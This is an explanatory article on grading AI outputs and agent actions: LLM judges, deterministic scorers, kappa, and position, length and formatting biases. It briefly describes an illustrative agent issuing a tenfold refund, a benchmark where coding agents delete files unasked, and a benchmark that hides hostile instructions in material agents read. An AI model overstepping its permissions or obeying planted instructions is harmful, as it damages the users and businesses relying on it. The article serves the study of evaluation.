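# Deterministic scoring and LLM-as-a-judge: grader bias and the separation of agent actions from content quality

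## How language model outputs and agent actions are graded

An evaluation of an AI system, or "eval", gives the system an input and grades the result. For large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the grader can be a person, a program that applies fixed rules, or another language model. Researchers call this last method LLM-as-a-judge, and the grading model an LLM judge. A deterministic scorer is a program that gives the same label every time it receives the same record and the same rules. Many language models now work as agents, which means they use tools to take actions such as sending email, running code or changing a database. Evaluators of agents therefore have to grade both what the agent writes and what it does.

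An agent can write a good reply and take the wrong action in the same run. Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, issues a refund of $400, and replies with an apology, a clear account of the refund policy and a date by which the money will arrive. An LLM judge instructed to grade the reply's tone and clarity gives it 9 out of 10. A deterministic scorer that compares the refund with the price of the order fails the run. Both grades are correct, but averaging them would hide the $360 loss.

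A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments, such as the agent's request to run the refund function with an amount of 400. The trajectory is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results, and the end state is the condition of the files, database and accounts after the run. Action classification assigns a run or a tool call to a category, such as permitted or forbidden, based on what the agent did. Content quality is how good the written output is in clarity, tone, helpfulness and soundness of explanation.

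*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. It calls the trajectory a "transcript" and the end state an "outcome". A flight-booking agent may finish by telling the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of performance, and one task can have several.

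The guide recommends several trials per task because agents behave differently from run to run. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time. A deterministic scorer always gives the same trajectory the same label, but it doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

### Code, model and human graders

Anthropic sorts graders into code-based, model-based and human. They differ in what they take in as well as in what they cost.

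| Grader | Receives | Returns | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Output text, tool calls, test results or end state | Pass or fail, a category or a count | Fast, cheap, reproducible, easy to debug | Brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern; little nuance |
| LLM judge | A prompt with the criteria, the output or trajectory, and sometimes a reference answer | A score or a choice, often with a written explanation | Copes with open-ended tasks and free text | Can vary between runs; costs more than code; needs calibration against people |
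| Human | The same material, with guidelines | A rating, a preference or a comment | Closest to expert judgement; the usual standard for calibrating LLM judges | Slow and expensive |

An LLM judge works in one of two formats. In pairwise judging, it receives two outputs and returns the better one or a tie. In pointwise judging, it receives one output and returns a score, often from 1 to 10. The number of possible pairs grows quickly as systems are added, from 15 for 6 systems to 190 for 20. Pointwise judging avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences, and its scores may shift when the evaluator changes the judge model.

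The two formats can also give different impressions of the same answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models grade 29 pairs of good answers in both formats, 50 times each. On a ten-point scale, the paired answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. Both judges still picked winners in pairwise mode, where a verdict shows which answer the judge preferred but not by how much.

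### The origin of LLM judging

The term "LLM-as-a-judge" and the standard method date from the first wave of chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to measure which assistants people preferred on open-ended questions. These questions have no reference answer, and the researchers thought it would be extremely hard to write a rule-based program to grade the responses. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing and mathematics, and collected answers from six models. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the answers, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on them.

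GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures exclude ties. On first-turn answers, excluding ties removed more than a third of the votes comparing GPT-4 with humans. When ties are included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random verdicts. The paper also named three biases that later research has studied: position bias (favouring an option for its place in the prompt), verbosity bias (favouring longer answers) and self-enhancement bias, now often called self-preference. It did not have enough data to confirm self-enhancement bias.

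GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer judges agree with human labels at nearly the same rate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 later judges on MT-Bench comparisons, including models released in early 2026. Raw agreement with the human labels, again excluding human ties, ranged from 79% to 85%. The rate has probably changed so little because people agree with one another only about 81% of the time on this benchmark, which leaves little room for a better judge to score higher.

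### Repeatability, validity and freedom from bias

Agreement figures combine three separate properties of a grader. A grader is repeatable if it always gives the same verdict on the same input. It is valid if its verdicts reflect the concept the evaluator set out to measure. It is unbiased if its errors do not favour one side of a comparison.

Repeatability is the easiest to test because it needs no correct answers. Yagubyan measured it with a flip rate, the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the majority verdict on the same question. The average was 13.6%, but many questions produced no flips, while 28% had flip rates above 20%. These numbers probably overstate the problem for ordinary use. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, and their order changed at random between trials, so the flips reflect both chance and position effects. Setting the temperature (the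 parameter that controls randomness in a model's output) to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. Taking the majority verdict over repeated trials also helped, and on average 11 trials were enough to match the majority verdict from 50 trials with 95% probability.

A deterministic scorer passes this test by construction, but that doesn't show that its scores are valid. For example, a rule might label a reply a refusal whenever it contains "sorry" or "I can't". Such a rule is a heuristic, a simple check that stands in for a harder concept. It will always label the kettle reply a refusal, because the reply opens with an apology, even though the agent paid out ten times what it owed. It will also always miss the refusal in "That is not something I will help with".

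Real evaluations contain rules of this kind. Anthropic describes a grader for CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published computations, that rejected the answer 96.12 because the expected value was 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark and later 95%. The fixes made between those two scores also covered ambiguous tasks, unrepeatable tasks and the software around the model, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from fixing the rounding rule.

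LLM judges can also be stable but invalid. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck on one reading. They edited scientific claims and tested whether judges could tell when a claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, length or formatting and should not have affected the verdict. Others changed the claim itself, such as replacing "in this basin" with "in all basins" in a claim about an improvement, and should have changed the verdict. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct answer.

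The researchers tested seven judges in four domains and compared them at settings where each kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. The judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of those edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Overclaiming is a narrow and subtle concept, so the 31.9% figure should not be generalized to other tasks. On any task, however, even perfect stability does not guarantee any sensitivity, since a judge that always returned the same verdict would keep it on 100% of the harmless edits and change it on 0% of the edits that mattered.

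Bias concerns how a scorer's errors are distributed. Suppose two agents each break a rule in 20 of 100 runs, and a scorer misses ten of the 40 violations. If it misses five by each agent, it reports 15 violations for each, which understates the problem but still shows that the agents performed equally. If all ten missed violations are by one agent, it reports 10 for that agent and 20 for the other, so the first agent wrongly appears better.

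*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a failure of this type in a system of cooperating agents. The study was meant to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but the judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's error. This mismatch was correlated with the condition under test, so it biased the comparison, whereas random error would only have added noise. A better model would not have helped, since the labels of three capable judges reproduced the failure under the original scoring.

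A judge can be highly repeatable and still strongly biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had reliability above 0.95 on repeated runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But their verdicts departed from an even split between the two answer positions by 19.2 and 12.5 percentage points.

### Errors and chance agreement

To check a grader, evaluators compare its labels with labels they trust more, usually those of people. A false positive occurs when the grader reports a property that is absent, and a false negative when it misses one that is present. Imagine that a person and an LLM judge both label 100 agent runs as violations or clean:

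| | Person: violation | Person: clean |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge: violation | 2 | 5 |
| Judge: clean | 5 | 88 |

The judge and the person agree on 90 of 100 runs. But if the person is right, the judge caught two of the seven violations, and five of the seven runs it flagged were false positives.

Raw agreement looks good here because nearly every run is clean, and two graders who rarely report a violation will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa subtracts that expected agreement:

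κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. In the example, both graders label 7% of runs "violation" and 93% "clean". They would both choose "violation" by chance in 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049 of cases and both choose "clean" in 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649, so pₑ is about 0.87. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each grader had labelled half the runs as violations, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. A program that labelled every run clean would agree with the person 93% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

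The correction for chance explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa that Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench. They attribute the whole gap, 34 to 41 points across the 21 judges, to this correction. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51, but with two equally common options, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the raw figure excludes cases that people called ties, while kappa includes them. Zheng and colleagues reported 66% agreement with ties included, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49 if the chance rate is one third.

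Kappa also depends on the task. On JudgeBench, a benchmark whose labels record objective correctness, the same 21 judges ranged from 0.27 to 0.88.

Kappa is hard to interpret when one label is very rare. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts checked the same annotations and agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067 because almost all the annotations were in the class "correct". The paper relies instead on PABAK, an adjusted statistic, which was 0.853. With two labels, however, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it doesn't show whether the experts agreed on the rare errors.

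Safety evaluations often have such lopsided labels, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures. Publishing all four counts, as in the table of violations, is better still because readers can compute any statistic they want and see how many of the rare cases the grader caught.

### Scoring methods in agent-safety benchmarks

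Most safety benchmarks for AI agents use rule-based scoring. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026. By their coding, 28 use rule-based scoring, seven use an LLM judge, four combine the two and one uses human-written rubrics. Elsewhere they call LLM judging the dominant paradigm, which contradicts their own count.

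Their entries for individual benchmarks show more clearly how the grading method depends on what is graded. Sixteen benchmarks test whether the agent performed a specific prohibited action, such as calling a tool that an attacker had named. Fifteen of these use rules, and the other, WASP, combines rules with a judge. All seven that depend on an LLM judge assess something broader, either the result of a whole task or a pattern of behaviour across many scenarios. These categories are approximate. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, is the only entry under human rubrics, but LLM judges help apply them.

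A benchmark's results depend on more than its scoring method. Li and colleagues compared twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found no sign that the safety rankings agreed (Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10). GPT-5.4 was among the safest models on AgentHarm, with an unsafe score of 0.04, but every attack on it succeeded on AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. The four benchmarks differ in the risk they test and the realism of their environments as well as in their scoring, so the disagreement cannot be attributed to the graders.

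Some newer benchmarks divide the grading between programs and an LLM judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracks 11 kinds of misbehaviour by coding agents. Programs detect seven of them by parsing the code or by comparing the files before and after the run, which can show that an agent deleted a file without being asked. An LLM judge reads the execution logs for the other four, including whether the agent inspected the files it needed and whether it wasted computing resources. Running code can alter a text file as a side effect, so the researchers checked those cases from the file comparison by hand to decide whether the agent had intended the change.

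## How the order of options changes a judge's verdict

In pairwise judging, one answer has to come first in the prompt. Its place has nothing to do with its quality, but it can decide the verdict. Evaluators check for this with a swap test, which has four steps:

1. Show the judge answer A first and answer B second, and ask which is better.
2. Exchange the two answers, leave everything else in the prompt unchanged, and ask again.
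3. Translate each verdict from a position into an answer. "The first one" means A in the first prompt and B in the second.
4. Compare the two results. If the same answer wins both times, or both verdicts are ties, the judge is consistent on this pair. Otherwise the verdict has flipped.

A judge that replies "the first one" both times has chosen A once and B once, but its replies look consistent until the third step.

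Suppose a judge compares answers from two agents, A and B, to 100 questions and returns these verdicts:

| Pairs | Winner when A is first | Winner when B is first |
|---:|---|---|
| 40 | A | A |
| 30 | B | B |
| 24 | A | B |
| 6 | B | A |

A wins 40 + 24 = 64% of the comparisons if it always comes first and 40 + 6 = 46% if it always comes second, which averages to 55%. An evaluator who ran only one order would report a clear win for A if A came first, or a narrow loss if it came second.

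### Measures of position bias

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defines three measures. One of them, repetition stability, is the share of repeated runs that return the most common choice for a given prompt, averaged over all prompts. A judge that answers A, A and B to the same prompt has a stability of two thirds on that prompt.

Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same result in both orders. In the example it is 0.70.

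Preference fairness shows which position benefits from the flips. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *p* the number of flips that favour the first position and *r* the number that favour the second. The raw score is

r × r/(p + r) − p × p/(p + r)

which simplifies to r − p. Shi and colleagues then rescale it to run from −1, when the first position wins every time, to +1, when the second does. For two answers the result is (r − p)/n, or (6 − 24)/100 = −0.18 in the example. A judge with 15 flips in each direction would score a perfectly fair 0, although it would still flip on 30% of pairs, so evaluators need both consistency and fairness.

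Shi and colleagues applied these measures to 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The judges compared answers from about 40 models on 22 tasks, eight from MT-Bench and 14 from DevBench, a software development benchmark. The study covers more than 150,000 evaluations. GPT-4 had a repetition stability of 0.97 on both benchmarks, but its position consistency was only 0.82 on MT-Bench and 0.83 on DevBench.

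The direction of the bias changed with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no position bias on MT-Bench, with a score of 0.01, but favoured the second position on DevBench, with 0.22. GPT-4 scored 0.02 on MT-Bench and −0.13 on DevBench, where it favoured the first position. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's bias once and subtract it from later results on other tasks.

Swapping the order of the answers changed verdicts most often when the answers were close in quality. The researchers measured the quality gap by how far a model's win rate against a fixed baseline was from 50%, and every judge was more consistent when the gap was larger. The length of the answers and prompts had very little effect on consistency.

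Part of the quality-gap result follows from how the win rate is calculated. Each flip counts as half a win, so a judge that flipped on every pair would give every model a win rate of 50%, and so a gap of zero. A model can reach a 90% win rate only if the judge flips on at most 20% of its pairs. Shi and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found the same pattern using the difference between the two answers' scores, which makes it less likely that the pattern is only an artefact of that calculation.

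### Why repetition does not reveal the bias

Repeating a judgment measures how much the verdict varies when the prompt stays the same. The order of the options is part of that prompt, so position bias affects every repeat equally. If the judge in the example always behaves as the table shows, A will win 64% of the comparisons on every run in which it comes first. The judge's repetition stability will be a perfect 1.0, and averaging a thousand runs will still give 64%.

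*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested the effect of order on four small open-weight judges, set to choose the most probable output at each step. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, but reversing the order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. Shi and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku had a stability of 0.90 on DevBench but gave the same result in both orders on only 23% of pairs.

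Majority voting has the same weakness if every vote uses the same prompt. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled repeated votes from a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The judge tended to make the same errors each time, so extra votes could not cancel them. In Yagubyan's experiment, the order changed at random between trials, so a majority verdict averaged over the order of the options as well as the random variation between votes.

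### Results for 21 recent judges

Norman and colleagues made the widest set of measurements on recent models. In March and April 2026, they ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks at temperature zero and collected about 541,000 judgments. They disabled or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the results may not apply to judges that reason at length before answering.

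| Benchmark | Pairs | What the labels record | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Average fall from raw agreement to kappa |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---:|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Human preference | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Objective correctness | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Chosen and rejected answers | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10 points |

If there were two equally common labels, the correction for chance would lower the average figure by about 9 points on RewardBench, 21 on JudgeBench and 17 on MT-Bench. The observed falls on RewardBench and JudgeBench are close to these estimates. The observed fall on MT-Bench is much larger than the estimate, which supports the earlier explanation that the raw figure there leaves out human ties.

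The choice of benchmark also changed which judges ranked highest. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all three benchmarks. The rankings exaggerate some of these changes because the kappas of all 21 judges on MT-Bench are within 0.14 of each other. Llama's drop was real, however, because its kappa was 0.05 below the best judge's on MT-Bench and 0.59 below on JudgeBench.

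RewardBench also shows how a fixed order can invalidate a test. Its standard loader for this type of evaluation puts every chosen answer first. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%, and kappa would be zero for every judge because the correct label never varies. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomizing the order of the answers in each pair.

Seventeen of the judges also did repeated runs in both orders. Their average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, where many judges find the pairs harder. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from just under 4% to about 2%, and these two judges also had the highest kappas on JudgeBench. This fits the idea that position matters most when a judge can't tell which answer is better.

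Qwen 3 8B, one of the two repeatable but biased judges mentioned earlier, had both the highest repeatability on MT-Bench and the highest flip rate (18.9%). The other, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a flip rate of 12.2%. Norman and colleagues call this combination of repeatability and bias the consistency-bias paradox.

Their position-bias figures, which measure how far the first position's share of verdicts is from 50%, are harder to interpret than the flip rates, which are safer evidence of an order effect. In the 100-pair example, the first position wins 118 of 200 verdicts, or 59%, so the bias is 0.09. If a judge never returns a tie, its bias can't exceed half its flip rate. Yet Qwen 3 8B's reported bias is 0.192, slightly more than its whole flip rate. Ties may be the reason, because if they count in the total but not as a win for either position, they push the first position's share below 50%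 even when the judge favours neither.

Other recent studies confirm that the size of the effect depends on the task as well as the judge. Yang and colleagues found flip rates on LLMBar of 32% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12–15% for the much stronger MiniMax models. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot responses containing advertising, eight judges averaged 31.4%, and the lowest rate was 24.4%. Norman and colleagues report a position bias of only 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on SummEval, a set of news summaries, order affected 908 of its comparisons, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second both times.

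### Remedies and their costs

The most common remedy is to judge every pair in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a verdict if it is the same in both orders and recording a tie if it changes. In the example, A wins 40 pairs, B wins 30, and the other 30 are ties. If a tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 55%, the same as the average over the two orders.

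Judging each pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of judgments. Comparing 20 systems on 80 questions involves 190 pairs of systems and 15,200 pairs of answers, so it needs 30,400 judgments. Longer lists need more orders. When Shi and colleagues asked judges to pick the best of three answers, they used three orders so that each answer appeared once in each position.

Recording flips as ties also makes ties harder to interpret, since a tie may mean that the answers are equally good or that the judge could not tell which was better. An evaluator can avoid this confusion by reporting flips separately from the ties that the judge returned in both orders. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found a similar problem with a different remedy, which was to instruct judges to ignore citations and other features of presentation. The stricter instructions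 turned some verdicts into ties even where human annotators agreed that one answer was better.

The evaluator can also drop the flipped pairs, but that changes the result. In the example, this leaves 70 pairs, and A wins 57% of them. It also removes the closest comparisons, which may be the ones the evaluator most wants to settle.

Random order needs only one judgment per pair. It gives the right win rate on average, but A has an even chance of winning each of the 30 position-sensitive pairs. In the example, this chance alone gives A's win rate a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points around 55%. The error shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Unlike the swap test, random order doesn't show which verdicts depended on position.

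It may be possible to reserve the second judgment for pairs whose verdicts are likely to flip. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a judge's internal activations, recorded just before its first verdict. Given one pair that flipped and one that did not, the classifier assigned the higher risk to the pair that flipped 62–85% of the time, depending on the judge. They did not test how many judgments this would save, and the method requires access to the judge's activations, which providers of closed models do not give.

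None of these methods recovers the correct verdict on a flipped pair. If careful human readers preferred A in all 30 flipped pairs in the example, A's true win rate would be 70%, but balancing the order would still give 55%. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. The four judges tested by Shaik and colleagues matched the correct label only 60–69% of the time on the JudgeBench pairs where their verdicts did not flip.

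### Order effects when grading a single item

When a judge decides whether a single action was permitted, such as the shop agent's $400 refund, there is no A/B order to swap. But the prompt may still list criteria, possible labels or scores, and worked examples. Changing the order within any of these lists can change the grade.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the order of score options affects a judge's scores. Five judges graded single answers from 1 to 5 using a written description of each score. The researchers then listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1, or in random order, without changing what any score meant. This changed 19–28% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset and the new order, usually by one point. It changed up to 46% of Qwen3-8B's scores. Replacing the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals changed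 16–23% of GPT-4o's scores. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which can occur even at temperature zero.

Changes in a judge's scores do not always reduce their agreement with human scores. On BiGGen Bench, one of the four datasets, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores was 0.57 with the usual order, 0.58 with the descending order and 0.59 with a random order. For Qwen3-8B, the random order lowered the correlation from 0.51 to 0.48. Adding a reference answer marked as worth 5 points changed over 45% of GPT-4o's scores but brought them closer to human scores.

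Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separated a judge's preference for a position from its preference for a score. They used ten orderings in which each of the five scores appeared twice in each position, so a judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position more often, 27.8% of the time compared with 16.8% for the last.

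When a judge graded several criteria in one prompt, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, moving a criterion up or down the list also shifted its average score by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Grading each criterion in a separate prompt would remove this effect but would require one call per criterion.

Li, Dou and colleagues advise against random orders, which they say make the prompt less coherent. Xu and colleagues found random orders useful, but they averaged each score over several orders. Averaging over ten different orders improved agreement with human ratings, mainly for strongly biased judges. Three orders gave 70% of that improvement, while repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8% of it. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect.

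Of these effects, label order is the most relevant to action classification. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten models sort 200 film reviews into five numbered classes, from very negative to very positive. Reversing the list, so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative", changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of the classifications. The reversal also changed what the numbers meant, so the result combines both effects. Moving the worked examples had a larger effect on some models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 61.5% of its classifications across three placements.

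Wang and colleagues also separated order effects from chance by running the same prompt twice with random sampling. GPT-5.4 changed 5% of its classifications when they repeated the prompt and 10% when they reversed the order of the labels. For six of the ten models, reversing the order changed significantly more classifications than repeating the prompt did.

These experiments graded text, so the effect on judgments about actions could be larger or smaller. Their results also conflict on short label lists such as "permitted" and "forbidden". Wang and colleagues found that reducing the number of classes made models more accurate and more stable. Xu and colleagues found that most of their judges had a stronger position preference with two score options than with three or five. An evaluator can measure the effect for a particular judge by having it classify a sample of actions with the labels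 in both orders, and repeating one of the orders to measure ordinary variation.

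## How length and style change a grade

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer output when quality is equal. It is hard to measure because a longer answer is sometimes better, as when it includes a step, a warning or an example that the shorter one lacks. A judge that usually picks the longer answer is therefore not necessarily biased.

A correlation between length and score doesn't show whether a judge favors length or the longer answers are better. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of agents that do legal research, models that wrote longer answers also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with answers of about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 and the expert reference answers averaged 536. *Legal Research Bench* attributes the correlation to more capable models writing longer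 answers. If so, even an unbiased judge would tend to score longer answers higher on this data. A bias toward length can also exist without a correlation. If the longer answers in a dataset are usually worse, the points a judge adds for length may offset the points it takes off for quality.

Controlled edits avoid this problem by changing an answer's length but not its substance. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses pairs from JudgeBench in which one answer is correct. GPT-4o lengthens only the incorrect answer, by about 50%, and is told to add redundant phrasing and restated examples but no new facts or arguments. If a judge then switches from the correct answer to the padded one, length is the likely cause.

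Evaluators can also test whether a judge favours length over correctness. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs short correct reasoning with long incorrect reasoning, and long correct reasoning with short incorrect reasoning. In its hardest cases, the correct answer is only "Final Answer: X" and the wrong one is a long argument by a strong model. A judge that favours length will be more accurate when the long answer is correct than when the short one is.

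An evaluator can also delete half of a good answer and check that the judge prefers the original. A judge that responds only to length will pick the longer answer in both this deletion test and the padding test, whereas one that responds to content will pick it only in the deletion test.

### The length-controlled win rate

An evaluator who can't edit the answers can adjust the scores for length after grading. The best-known adjustment comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. Its judge, based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the tested model's answer with a fixed baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

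*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change a model's win rate. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

They then fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts. With a fixed baseline, it simplifies to:

P(model wins) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ)

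The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts any number z into a probability. The three terms inside it are:

- **Model:** θ is the model's overall strength relative to the baseline.
- **Length:** d is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is how strongly the verdicts follow length. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less and less.
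- **Instruction:** γ is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the model's chance of winning.

The researchers calculated the adjusted win rate by setting the length term to zero, as if both answers were equally long, and averaging the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

Suppose that on one instruction the model term is −0.40, the instruction term is 0.10 and the length coefficient φ is 0.80. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.80 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The three terms add up to 0.31, which gives the model a 58% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.30 and the chance falls to 43%.

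The adjustment narrowed the range for the baseline model from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Some of the remaining drop for concise answers may be deserved, since a shorter answer can leave out something useful. Across 38 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

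The regression doesn't distinguish filler from substance. If a model's longest answers are also its most substantive, and they win, the regression attributes some of that success to length. A developer could also exploit the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters but left intact those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Penalizing large values of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

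### Five judges and four remedies

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (not the position-bias study by Shi and colleagues, which has the same main title), tested five judges with several kinds of controlled pair:

- **Expansion:** 50 pairs of a short answer and a version with added filler, averaging 64 and 178 words.
- **Truncation:** 25 pairs of a full answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length.
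- **Formatting:** 50 pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. Each judge saw these pairs in both orders.
- **Position:** 50 pairs of identical answers.

The judges could return a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer, so it runs from −1 to +1.

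| Judge | Preference for longer answer (expansion) | Chose full answer (truncation) | Preference for markdown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

All five judges could recognize a more complete answer, but three also rewarded filler. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards brevity, but it favored the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one in 50 pairs, which could be chance. Even a real preference for brevity may not be a bias, since filler can make an answer worse.

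In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the model that was supposed to expand the original answer made it shorter. Soumik scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer, but in those pairs the longer answer was the unpadded original. One of the paper's summary claims is still that every judge preferred concise answers, which contradicts the corrected scores in the table.

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. To compare this with human preference, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in 30 of the pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% for Claude, 73% for Llama and 53% for GPT-4o. Two annotators are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, and they saw rendered headings and bullets, whereas a language model reads the raw symbols. Still, the 40-point gap between the annotators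 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is unlikely to come from sampling error alone.

The preference for markdown also depended on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics (+1.00), but their scores for creative writing were only +0.25 and 0.00. Some of the preference may be justified for technical answers, because layout may help readers follow them.

Soumik compared eight remedies with a plain prompt, and the main comparison covers four of them. The position swap records a tie when the verdict flips with the order of the answers. With the rubric, the judge scores five criteria, including completeness and reasoning depth. The third remedy is a prompt that requires step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and the fourth combines the other three. The table shows how much each remedy changed agreement with the reference labels, in percentage points, on 400 MT-Bench pairs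 and about 200 LLMBar pairs.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Position swap | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% / 74.0% | +0.8 / −4.0 | +2.0 / 0.0 | +7.2 / +13.0 | +11.5 / +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% / 80.0% | +4.7 / −1.5 | +2.0 / +2.0 | +2.0 / +3.0 | +7.5 / +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% / 66.5% | +3.0 / −6.5 | +2.2 / −8.0 | +1.0 / +4.0 | +4.5 / −13.0 |
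| GPT-4o | 65.0% / 73.4% | +1.5 / −11.1 | −1.0 / −1.5 | +0.4 / +3.0 | +0.7 / −8.1 |
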